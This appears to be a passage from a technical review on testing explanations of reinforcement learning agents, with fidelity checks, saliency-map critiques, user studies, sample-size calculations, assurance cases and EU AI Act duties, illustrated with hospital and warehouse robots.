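The tester first turns the explanation into predictions. A rule, a policy graph or a decision tree supplies these directly. For a written explanation, someone who has never watched the robot can read it and write down what they expect the robot to do in each situation. The tester then records new runs and counts how often the predicted action matches the policy's. Setting aside every tenth step of the old runs isn't enough, because consecutive steps are nearly identical and the test data would be near copies of the original data.

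The match rate means little unless the tester compares it with that of a trivial predictor. If the robot drives forward at 90 per cent of steps, always predicting "forward" is right 90 per cent of the time. Predicting that the robot will repeat its last action is often even more accurate. If the robot changes its action 20 times in a 600-step run, that prediction is right about 97 per cent of the time. It's worth counting matches separately at the steps where the action changes.

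Suppose a test of the hospital robot covers 10,000 steps:

| | Steps | Explanation right | "Forward" right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody near | 9,900 | 9,702 (98%) | 8,910 (90%) |
| Person near | 100 | 40 (40%) | 50 (50%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,742 (97.4%) | 8,960 (89.6%) |

The explanation looks excellent overall, but when a person is near the agent, its predictions are less accurate than always guessing "forward". Ordinary runs contain few such states, so the tester should create more of them in a simulator. By the rule of three, 300 correct predictions in a row, each from a separate run, would show with about 95 per cent confidence that the explanation is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time when a person is near.

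The tester also has to repeat the test under changed conditions. For example, the message "slowing down: person ahead" would fail in a simulated building without handrails.

### Testing saliency maps

A saliency map doesn't predict an action, so it needs a different test. To make the map, a program typically covers or blurs a small patch of the image, measures how much the network's output changes, and repeats this across the whole image. The patches that change the output most get the strongest colour. People can easily read too much into the map by concluding that the agent "looks at" the coloured objects and building a story about its strategy from there.

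In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) checked how often researchers had tested explanations drawn from saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents based on these maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three of their own explanations on agents trained to play Atari games. They altered the game itself, for instance by moving an object, and made new saliency maps. Blurring part of a picture, by contrast, creates an image that the game could never produce, and the network's reaction to it may be weak evidence of how the network plays.

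In the first example, Breakout, maps highlighted the tunnel that forms in the wall of bricks, and a popular explanation was that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. Instead it faded when the wall moved left and grew stronger when the wall moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.

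In the maze game Amidar, the saliency maps highlighted the on-screen score. When Atrey and colleagues froze the score, ran it backwards or replaced it with random numbers, the agent earned less reward, usually because it died sooner. The maps had therefore correctly marked the score as relevant. But the highlighting stayed much the same whichever change they made, and its correlation with the loss of reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, so the maps gave almost no information about how the agent used the score.

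The third story was that the Amidar agent watches enemies more closely as they approach. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between an enemy's distance and its highlighting were weak, some positive and some negative. Moving the enemies nearer or farther away barely changed the highlighting, so the pattern people thought they saw was not there.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but can't confirm them. Their experiments covered only two games and one training algorithm, but their conclusion also applies well to other agents.

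### Better tests, and mixed results

Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports a later comparison, on agents for four Atari games, of five methods that make saliency maps by covering or disturbing parts of the image. One check scrambled the network's learned weights a layer at a time, starting with the last. If a map hardly changes after this, it can't be describing what the network learned. Most methods passed, but maps from a widely used one, from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), depended little on the last layer, which has the most direct influence on the action. The original formula measured changes in the outputs for all actions at once, and Huber largely fixed the problem by measuring only the chosen action's output.

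The second check started with the whole image hidden and uncovered about 1 per cent of it at a time, beginning with the pixels that the map rated most important. If the map is right, the network's output for the chosen action should recover quickly. For the Pac-Man agent, the same basic method scored as follows, with higher numbers better:

| | Test hides pixels with black | Test hides pixels with noise |
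|---|---|---|
| Map made with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Map made with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Depending on the colour of the patches, the map was either far better than a random map or worse than one. No method did well in every version of the test. In two games, when the test hid pixels with noise and measured the agent's preference between actions, random maps at first beat all five methods, but changing the type of patch improved some of the methods.

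Part of the difficulty is that Q-values combine how good the situation is with how much better one action is than the others. The score on the Pac-Man screen is a good indicator of how the game is going but doesn't help in choosing the next move. Methods suited to explaining how good the situation is often highlighted the score, but SARFA, which did best at explaining the choice between actions, did not highlight it in any of the maps Huber looked at. Huber advises researchers to decide which of the two they want to explain, then use systematic tests to choose the method and its settings. Adjusting the settings until the map looks sensible can produce a convincing picture that doesn't match the network.

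### Testing understanding

Once an explanation has passed the fidelity test, the hospital can try it on the people who will use it. Four tasks have answers that the tester can know in advance:

| Task | Example | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour | A bed blocks the passage. What will the robot do? | The policy's action in that state |
| Choose an agent | Which of these two robots is safer? | Collision rates over many simulated runs |
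| Find a fault | When does this robot fail to stop? | A fault that the tester planted |
| Decide when to intervene | Press the button if the robot needs stopping. | What happens in the simulator if nobody presses it |

An explanation that helps people with one task doesn't necessarily help them with another. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, researchers trained a faulty Breakout agent that relied on hint pixels in the image. Most people who watched plain videos thought it was following the ball, but 67.7 per cent of those who saw saliency maps correctly named the hint pixels. Yet *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that people who saw maps of the important objects predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves no better than people who saw plain screenshots. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) reported a similar result for image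 classifiers in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, where maps taught people which features mattered to the network but were of very limited help in predicting its output for a new image. Such maps can therefore show a developer that an agent depends on something it shouldn't, but may not help a nurse who needs to know what a robot will do next.

The questions should cover situations that did not appear in the explanation, so that people can't answer from memory. The comparison group should spend the same time watching plain recordings of the robot. Asking for a confidence rating and a reason with each answer also helps distinguish real insight from lucky guesses, which receive the same score.

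The intervention task is the best test of *appropriate trust*, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Suppose nurses watch 40 clips of a robot, 20 of which will end in a collision unless they press stop. Without an explanation, they stop the robot in 12 of the dangerous clips and 6 of the harmless ones. With an explanation, they stop it in 6 dangerous clips and 2 harmless ones. The explanation makes them trust the robot more and interrupt it less, but they let 14 collisions happen instead of 8.

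### Ratings of satisfaction and trust

Many researchers also ask users what they thought of the explanation, often with questions adapted from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). In the version in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), users rate their agreement with seven statements from 1 to 5. The statements cover whether users know how the system works and how to use it, whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed, complete and useful for their goals, and whether it shows how accurate the system is. A similar checklist lets researchers who did not build the system judge the explanation. To measure trust, researchers ask users how far they would rely on the system.

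These ratings record what people believe about their own understanding. *Measures for explainable AI* warns that satisfied users may have only a partial or incorrect understanding of a system, and that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated systems. Having to explain the system aloud can correct this. The robot's message about a person ahead would probably be rated highly on all seven statements, because it is short, clear and apparently complete, and users could not tell from its wording that it is false.

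Users also rate only the explanations they see. *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022) describes a classifier whose explanations gave the share of similar past cases with the same outcome. Sometimes the share was so low that it undermined the classifier's decision. Such cases were rare, so people who rated a handful of explanations were unlikely to see one.

A higher trust rating is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy, and testing one reliable agent can't show whether people would have trusted an unreliable one just as much. Ratings are still worth collecting because users such as nurses will ignore a screen they find irritating. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sensibly has participants make predictions first and then fill in a separate satisfaction survey.

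### Three studies with Pac-Man agents

Huber and colleagues measured understanding, appropriate trust and satisfaction together. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards, so the researchers knew what each agent was pursuing and how well it played.

The first study, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* by Huber, Weitz and colleagues, showed 133 online participants clips of three agents. One agent played for the normal score, one only for the power pills that let Pac-Man eat ghosts, and one had an extra penalty for being caught. Each participant saw five short clips per agent, either picked at random from the agent's games or chosen by the varied version of HIGHLIGHTS. Half the participants also saw a green saliency map laid over the video.

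Participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. Then they saw the agents in pairs and picked the one they would want to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for each correct choice:

| | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for selecting objects | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 2.55 |
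| Better agent chosen, out of 3 | 1.63 | 2.1 | 1.95 | 2.13 |
| Satisfaction when describing agents, out of 5 | 3.17 | 3.63 | 3.12 | 3.52 |

Guessing would give 1.5 correct choices out of 3, so people who saw random clips learned almost nothing about which agent was better. HIGHLIGHTS clips significantly improved both scores when there were no maps. With maps, they improved the object score but did not significantly improve the choice of agent.

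The maps had no significant benefit on any measure. With random clips, they halved the score for selecting objects. The researchers tested only whether maps helped, and got a p-value of 0.965. A test for harm would have given roughly 0.035, which is low enough to take seriously, though one such result among many comparisons could be chance. Satisfaction ratings hardly changed, so they did not reflect the drop.

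Some results weakly favoured the maps. With HIGHLIGHTS clips, written descriptions of the agents scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088), mainly because more people noticed that the agents attended to the area around Pac-Man. But participants referred to the green highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave. In pilot studies, some people misread widely scattered highlighting as a sign that the agent was considering more information, when it had not learned what was important. The few participants with AI training were better at choosing agents when they had maps. Huber therefore suggests maps as a debugging tool for experts, although the evidence comes from 17 people across four groups.

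The second study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) by Septon and colleagues, replaced the maps with bar charts that used reward decomposition to split the agent's expected reward into components. The analysis covered 159 participants, who judged agents' priorities. Those who saw the bar charts did much better than those who saw only clips, whether the clips were chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random. Without the charts, participants did better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones, but adding HIGHLIGHTS to the charts made no significant difference overall.

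This is partly because the task asked which rewards the agent valued, and the bars nearly gave the answer by showing how much of each reward it expected. Huber acknowledges that the task may have suited the method. Huber also says that HIGHLIGHTS helped with one hard comparison, between blue ghosts and normal pills. About 30 per cent of people with HIGHLIGHTS got it right, compared with 20 per cent of those with bars and random moments. Guessing among three answers would give 33 per cent, so this is weak evidence that HIGHLIGHTS helped.

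The third study tested *counterfactual* images, which show how a scene would have to change for the agent to act differently. Participants could use a slider to blend the real scene into the altered one. All three groups saw HIGHLIGHTS moments. The first group saw nothing else, the second also saw counterfactuals from an older method, and the third also saw counterfactuals from Huber's method, GANterfactual-RL. The groups scored 0.8, 1.18 and 1.65 out of 3, respectively, when asked to identify what mattered to three agents.

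The best group therefore understood the agents about twice as well as the group without counterfactuals, but it was no better at choosing which agent would score more points or survive longer. Huber argues that people can know what an agent is pursuing without knowing whether pursuing it is a good plan. In this game, an aggressive agent can score more by eating ghosts, although people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. A nurse might similarly learn that a robot favours the service passage without knowing whether the passage is safer.

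Satisfaction moved in the opposite direction from understanding. People shown no counterfactuals rated their satisfaction 3.77 out of 5 on average, and people shown the older kind rated it 3.20. Those shown the better kind were no more satisfied, and some complained of visual glitches in the images.

The gain in understanding may be somewhat inflated. Each group began with 30 people, and the researchers removed anyone who never looked at the counterfactuals, gave nonsensical answers or finished far too quickly. This left all 30 in the group without counterfactuals but only 23 in the best group. The rule about looking at the counterfactuals could remove careless people only from the groups that had them.

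Huber concludes from the three studies that explanations built into an agent, such as reward decomposition, work better than those added afterwards. That may be true, but the studies differed in their tasks and how they displayed the explanations. The maps appeared over video, while the bars and counterfactuals came with still images. A direct test would need the same agents, questions and display for all three types of explanation.

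### Tests in air traffic control

In a TU Wien thesis, *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, Hamm (2026) tested three kinds of explanation on 26 people from industry and science. The agents steered aircraft in the BlueSky-Gym simulator. Saliency maps showed which other aircraft most influenced a decision. Action heatmaps showed how the agent's choice would change across possible situations. The third method built the agent from several specialised policies and used readable rules to select between them, so that users could see whether the agent was keeping to its route or evading another aircraft.

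Hamm reports that understanding improved by 19 to 61 per cent, depending on the task. Trust rose by 0.22 on a five-point scale, and satisfaction was between 0.44 and 0.63, presumably a little above a neutral midpoint of zero. The gain in understanding is the most encouraging of these results. The methods suit different questions. A controller could use a heatmap to check whether a slightly later turn would still work, and the label "evading" to see the agent's current priority. The small rise in trust is harder to judge, because more trust would be dangerous if the agent sometimes fails to keep aircraft apart.

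Twenty-six people is a small sample, but controllers are hard to recruit. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* compared three levels of explanation in a study of 21 controllers, 11 of whom were still students.

### After-action review

Even with a good explanation, people may look at the wrong moments or stop at the first plausible story. Armed forces use after-action reviews to learn systematically from exercises, and Dodge describes a version for assessing AI agents. The assessor first establishes the rules and the agent's objectives, then works through a series of decisions, writing down what happened, why, and how the agent could do better.

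Dodge reports an experiment in which people looked for faults in an agent, with ten known bugs to find. The averages per person were:

| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were right | 18% | 12% |

The review led people to report twice as many suspected bugs, and a larger share of their reports were correct. This is a substantial gain for a procedure that needs no new software. But the average person with the review still missed more than three-quarters of the bugs, and over 80 per cent of the reports were wrong, so the hospital would need several assessors, and a developer to check their reports. If each assessor independently had a 23 per cent chance of finding any given bug, five together would find about 73 per cent of the bugs. In practice they would find fewer, because some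 bugs are hard for everyone to find.

The assessor could also write down what they expect the hospital robot to do before seeing each action. A wrong prediction immediately shows where the assessor misunderstands the robot, and the record of predictions can also be used to test their understanding.

Dodge also studied how well people can detect small differences between agents. The researchers made "mutant" agents by adding noise to a network that plays a game like noughts and crosses, and asked people to rank them by quality. The hospital could do the same with simulated robots whose collision rates it knows. If nurses can tell a rate of 1 in 10 from 1 in 1,000 but not from 1 in 20, the explanation is too coarse for choosing between suppliers whose robots have similar collision rates.

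### Common faults in user studies

Many researchers test explanations on students, as the ASQ-IT study of fault-finding did. Students are easy to recruit, but they don't work night shifts or bear responsibility for a patient's injury. Other researchers choose a weak comparison, such as random clips, or leave out a control group that sees no explanations, as in the xSRL study. In the studies of team plans, the researchers wrote the questions in advance, so the results show that people can understand the answers, but not that they would have thought to ask the questions themselves.

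For a hospital, the most serious omission is a test of whether users trust the agent less when it becomes unsafe. Huber's participants chose between agents with different abilities, but no agent deteriorated while they were relying on it. A tester could study this in a simulator by swapping in a faulty version of the robot halfway through the session, without telling the nurses, and counting the runs before they begin to intervene. The explanation helps if nurses who have it intervene sooner than a group without it.

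Differences in method also make results hard to compare. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 25142* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly) describes a meeting where researchers called for standard measures and reusable study designs.

### How many people to test

Suppose nurses who watch plain recordings predict the robot's behaviour correctly 60 per cent of the time, and the hospital wants to know whether an explanation raises this to 75 per cent. If each nurse answers one question, the number needed in each group is

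n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.75. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 149,

or about 300 nurses in all. With 30 in each group, a common size in this field, the study would miss the difference about three times in four.

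Asking each nurse several questions reduces the number of nurses needed, but not in proportion, because a nurse who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right. With m questions each and a correlation of ρ between one nurse's answers, the hospital needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many answers as it would if they were independent. For ten questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is 2.8 times as many answers, or about 417 from 42 nurses in each group. Treating the answers as independent would suggest 15 nurses per group, which is far too few.

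The calculation applies separately to any subset of questions that matters on its own. If only two of the ten questions concern dangerous situations, the hospital needs about 90 nurses in each group to detect the same improvement on those two.

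## What a complete framework needs

Even if the hospital's supplier shows that an explanation helps nurses predict what a robot will do, the hospital still needs to know how often the robot hits people and whether several robots can work together safely. If the supplier retrains the robot next month, the hospital also needs to know which old results still hold. A complete framework would bring these answers together and keep them current.

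### Seven requirements

1. The framework shows safety and performance together, for the same version of the policy. A robot that never leaves its charger has a perfect safety record, and a reckless one may deliver every medicine on time.
2. It covers both single agents and teams. Robots that are safe alone can block a fire door together, but a developer who has to repair one of them needs an explanation of that robot.
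3. Users choose the questions. Designers can't predict which doorway a night nurse will ask about.
4. Every answer comes with the strength of its evidence. "No collisions" might rest on a proof about a model, a million runs or thirty runs, and the hospital should act differently in each case.
5. Someone measures fidelity, with separate results for rare and dangerous states. An explanation can be right 97 per cent of the time and still be wrong mostly when a person is near.
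6. Someone tests understanding on the people who will use the explanation, because even an accurate one can mislead them.
7. The supplier renews the evidence whenever the policy changes. A policy graph, a learned risk estimate and a count of clean runs all describe one particular policy, and may be wrong about the next.

Shefin and colleagues drew up an earlier list of requirements when they designed xSRL. It includes local and global explanations, language that users can read easily, tested fidelity, an account of how decisions change under attack, and tools for finding and repairing faults. The list suits a developer who works on one agent, but it leaves out teams, questions that users choose, and the strength of evidence.

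The right amount of detail depends on the stage of the work. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) recommends giving developers explanations they can compare between model versions. Experts who decide whether an agent is ready need summaries that still work for large models. End users need short, fast explanations that don't interrupt them. A framework therefore needs several displays that draw on the same evidence.

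Retzlaff and colleagues also note that these stages repeat. Once an agent is in use, its developers have to decide whether it should keep learning, keep a fixed policy, or be retrained when its surroundings change. An agent that keeps learning has no finished policy to test, so the hospital would do better to use fixed versions and test each one before installing it.

Renewal can sometimes reuse earlier results. A shield calculated from a model stays valid when the supplier retrains the network, because its guarantee depends only on the model and the safety requirement. A new corridor would invalidate the shield, because the model would no longer match the environment. A count of clean runs must restart after retraining, which is a strong reason to release new versions rarely.

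### Five systems against the requirements

Four of the five systems in the table below are familiar: xSRL, Rieder and colleagues' explainable shields, Amitai and colleagues' clip search ASQ-IT, and Boggess and colleagues' team query methods. The fifth, Kitware's *MIXTAPE*, is an open-source platform for training and examining teams of agents.

| | xSRL | Explainable shields | ASQ-IT | Team query methods | MIXTAPE |
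|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance together | Yes, as estimates | Safety only | Neither, only clips | Completed tasks only | Performance only |
| Single agents and teams | Single agents | Single agents | Single agents | Teams | Mainly teams |
| Questions chosen by users | No | Partly, about a state or a blocked action | Yes, from menus | Yes, from templates | Partly, by choosing runs and charts |
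| Strength of evidence | Not stated | Exact risk, in the model | Not stated | Partly, as "must" or "may" | Not stated |
| Fidelity | Measured, with low scores | Exact for the shield, unknown for the policy | Clips are recordings | Proved for the order of tasks in one run | No results reported |
| Understanding | Tested on 270 people | Not tested | Tested on 53 people | Tested in several studies | No results reported |
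| Renewal after a policy change | By hand | Needed only if the model or requirement changes | By hand | By hand | By hand, with tools for comparing training runs |

No system detects that a policy has changed and marks its old explanations as out of date. The explainable shields avoid the problem only because they don't explain the policy. Rieder and colleagues plan to focus future explanations on the states a trained policy visits most. That would connect the explanations to the policy, but retraining could then change which states need explaining, and the explanations might leave out a rare, dangerous state.

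No system reports how strong its evidence is for a safety claim about a trained policy. The shields come closest, but they calculate exact risk by assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the next step. In the team explanations, "must" and "may" describe only how certain the order of tasks is.

The first two rows show that no system explains both safety and performance for a team, which is the gap that matters most to a hospital with fifty robots. xSRL explains both for a single agent, and the team methods explain teams but don't cover safety.

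An engineer could fill part of the table by combining systems, for example by adding xSRL's risk estimates to the charts for teams and using ASQ-IT to find matching clips. All the tools would then need to define predicates the same way. If "person near" means within five metres in the clip search but within two in the shield, a nurse could find clips of the robot continuing to drive near a person and wrongly conclude that the shield had failed.

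### MIXTAPE

The software company Kitware developed MIXTAPE ("Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-Based AI Performance Evaluation") with Penn State University and funding from the US Army. XAI is short for explainable AI. According to Penn State's *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation*, the project began because many explanation programs worked for only one application. The partners set out to build parts that developers could reuse.

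Users can train agents with any of several standard algorithms, on a desktop computer or a supercomputer. A web page replays two runs side by side and offers several kinds of explanation. Reward decomposition charts show, for example, when a team prioritizes fighting over reaching its destination. Another tool represents a policy as a small state machine. According to Kitware, this representation was especially useful for understanding failures.

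A third tool tests for coordination by comparing activity inside the agents' neural networks. Researchers had used the underlying method to study the brains of two people working together, and the tool extends it to any number of agents. Similar activity doesn't prove coordination, because two robots may show it just from seeing the same closed door. A developer could check for this by showing the door to only one of them.

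Kitware built its own scenarios in the video game StarCraft II, with random starting positions and terrain made from real elevation data. It reports that it has validated the supercomputer setup and the terrain maps. It says its development process includes controlled user studies of performance, usability and appropriate trust, but its project page gives no results from them and no fidelity scores. For now, MIXTAPE is best seen as a tool for developers to try several explanation methods, and an assessor would still have to test the explanations it produces.

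### From explanations to an assurance case

An assurance case connects this material to the decision about whether to use the system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, requires the argument to be understandable as well as valid.

Such a case begins with a *claim*, for example that two robots collide in at most 1 in 1,000 shifts. The *argument* explains why the *evidence*, such as test results, supports the claim. A good case also records *doubts*, which are reasons the claim might be false even though the evidence is accurate. Engineers often draw this structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation.

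AMLAS divides the work into six stages that run alongside the development of the learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which uses the method for a car's emergency brake for pedestrians, notes that the process produces 34 separate pieces of evidence. The original method assumes that engineers train on a fixed set of data. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting, so Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted the stages:

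1. Engineers describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which safety requirements the agent has to meet.
2. They translate these into requirements that a developer can work with.
3. They write plans for training, internal testing and verification, in place of data sets.
4. Developers train one or more agents, record their design choices, including the reward, and pick the best agent.
5. A separate team verifies that agent. The developers don't see the verification plan beforehand, so they can't adjust the agent to pass it.
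6. Engineers install the agent in the full system, watch how it behaves and log its errors.

If a stage reveals a problem, the engineers return to an earlier one.

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones. The verification team ran 500 missions with random starting positions and 250 that started close to the obstacle. It also recorded 5,000 missions to build a simplified model for a model checker.

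| | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average | 17.52 on average |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The researchers concluded that the vehicle generally met its three requirements but violated two of them when it started near the obstacle. They recommended returning to the third stage. The special test revealed failures that random starts alone would have missed.

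An assessor should have more doubts than the paper records. With 500 missions, a success rate of 60.8 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of about 56 to 65 per cent, so the test doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60. For the same reason, the lower rate of 57.6 per cent near the obstacle could be due to chance. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones, but the team measured the average over missions, and an average of 15.51 steps is compatible with more than 20 unsafe steps in many missions. The upper bound on the collision rate near the obstacle is about 11 per cent, which is over the limit.

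The paper's formulas also contain two errors. The formula for reaching the goal uses the code for hitting the obstacle, so as written it requires the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which gives the vehicle 10 extra points for a crash. Both are probably misprints, since the vehicle learned to avoid the obstacle. A plain-language explanation beside each formula would make such errors much easier to spot.

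This method's main documents do not include an explanation of the agent's policy, although explanations would help at several stages. Imrie and colleagues mention a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage its load while earning a high reward. A policy graph would make this obvious, but a table of success rates would not. Imrie and colleagues also suggest that model checking might reveal an agent's tendency to pass close to objects, and the verification team could then test those situations more heavily. *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance* (Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues, 2023) presents ARLIN, an explainability toolkit that developers use to look for weaknesses in a trained network before deployment.

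In all these uses, tests settle the doubts that the explanation raises. An explanation can itself become evidence when the argument depends on a person making the correct decision.

### One branch for a two-robot warehouse

Suppose two robots share a fenced warehouse with a narrow aisle. A central shield tracks both by radio and stops any move that could lead to a collision. The claim is that the robots collide in at most 1 in 1,000 shifts.

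Testing this directly would take 3,000 clean shifts, or nearly three years at three shifts a day. The engineers use a different argument. A model checker has proved that the shield prevents every collision in the model, so the robots can collide only if one of the model's assumptions fails. The engineers list the assumptions and limit how often each can fail:

| How a collision could happen | Limit per shift | Evidence | Doubt |
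|---|---|---|---|
| The radio fails and a robot doesn't stop | 0.0002 | 1,500 shifts without a radio failure, and 30 staged failures in which the robots stopped | New shelving might block the signal |
| A robot takes too long to brake | 0.0005 | 30,000 braking tests, all short enough | The test robots had new tyres |
| A supervisor steers one robot into the other | 0.0003 | 200 correct decisions in a simulator | The supervisors knew it was a test |

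The limits come from the rule of three. The radio logs show that the radio fails in at most 1 in 500 shifts, and the staged failures show that a robot then fails to stop at most 1 time in 10, so both happen in at most 1 in 5,000 shifts. The braking tests show that at most 1 stop in 10,000 is long, and the robots stop near each other about five times a shift. Supervisors steer a robot by hand in 1 shift in 50, and the simulator test shows that they make a dangerous mistake at most 1.5 per cent of the time.

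The three limits add up to exactly 0.001, which leaves no room for unlisted causes, such as a visiting forklift. The total also depends on four bounds, each with up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the engineers can be only 80 per cent confident that all four hold. They would need to run more tests or make a weaker claim.

The last row of the table depends on an explanation. When supervisors take control, a screen shows them where the other robot may go next, and the 200 decisions test whether they understand what the screen shows. The decisions should come from many supervisors, because one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together. If the supplier redesigns the screen, the engineers have to repeat the test.

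Retraining the robots would not invalidate the shield's proof, but it could undermine the case. A new policy might use the aisle more often, so that the robots stop near each other twenty times a shift instead of five. The limit for braking would then rise from 0.0005 to 0.002, which is twice the whole allowance. The engineers should therefore keep counting these stops after the warehouse opens.

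A separate branch has to show that the same robots, with the same shield, deliver enough goods.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. It distinguishes the *provider*, who develops or supplies the system, from the *deployer*, such as a hospital that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the Act's text as of July 27, 2026, providers must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear".

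The instructions have to cover:

- the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy
- foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse
- any changes to the system that the provider planned when it was first assessed
- maintenance and software updates
- the measures for human oversight, including those that help people interpret the output
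- where relevant, how to collect and read the system's logs

Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. It does not name an explanation method, set a minimum fidelity or require a test on users, and it does not discuss teams of agents. Still, a provider would find it hard to defend an explanation as "correct" and comprehensible without checking either.

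Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that people tend to rely on it too much. A test of when nurses press the stop button would be good evidence of whether a provider has met this duty.

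The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

Robots in warehouses and hospitals are usually machinery, and under the same regulation, most of the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to machinery directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. These must reflect the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonised standards for AI in machinery are not yet available, but that the Machinery Regulation's general health and safety requirements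 apply anyway.

Whether a component is high-risk depends partly on whether it is a "safety component". The amended definition includes any component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so it clearly covers a shield against collisions. Software that only improves efficiency has no such purpose. However, the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, so a supplier can't assume that it excludes a network that drives the robot.

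Retraining raises legal as well as technical questions. A supplier that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start may keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. The recital that explains the rule does not mention retraining, so suppliers who plan to update their networks should get legal advice before relying on the exemption.

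### Language-model agents

Researchers have demonstrated these methods mostly in grid worlds, games and driving simulators. The largest shield that Rieder and colleagues explained had 232,216 entries and took 50 seconds to compute. Boggess and colleagues worked with at most nine agents and 19 tasks. Meanwhile, companies have begun to use large teams of *language-model agents*, in which a language model reads text and chooses the next action, such as running a command or writing to another agent.

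Reinforcement learning is part of how companies train these models. Retzlaff and colleagues describe the version used for ChatGPT, in which human feedback trains a second model to predict what people will like, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The methods in this field may therefore apply directly to language-model agents, but none of the five systems in the table has published results for them. Kitware only plans to connect MIXTAPE to such agents. MOSAIC, another platform, lets a reinforcement learning policy, a language model or a person take any agent's place in the same environment. Researchers could use it to check whether an explanation method that works for one kind of agent also works for another.

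Methods that need only a record of what an agent observed and did should carry over best. The 2026 test by GS and colleagues for agents with secret networks is one example, because it only counts failed runs. ASQ-IT also treats the agent as a black box, and a log of commands can replace the video. The rule "the agent never deletes a file before a person approves" has the same logical form as a rule about a robot and a door, and the search is quick enough for long logs.

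The diagrams that Boggess and colleagues build from separate logs also look suitable, since language-model agents often work at their own pace, but the method scales poorly. In the worst case, the time needed to remove redundant arrows grows with the fourth power of the number of tasks, so going from 19 tasks to 1,900 would multiply it by 100 million. The method for answering "when" questions scales even worse, because each additional predicate roughly triples the work. Nobody could read a diagram with 1,900 nodes anyway. Their approach also detects completed tasks partly from rewards, which a language-model agent usually doesn't receive while it works, so engineers would need another signal, such as a program passing its tests.

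An expert can list most of what matters in a warehouse aisle, but a fixed set of predicates has no obvious counterpart for a language-model agent, which may deal with any document, website or request. ASQ-IT's menus for the game Frogger allow nearly 11 billion different queries, but a user still can't ask about anything the expert left out.

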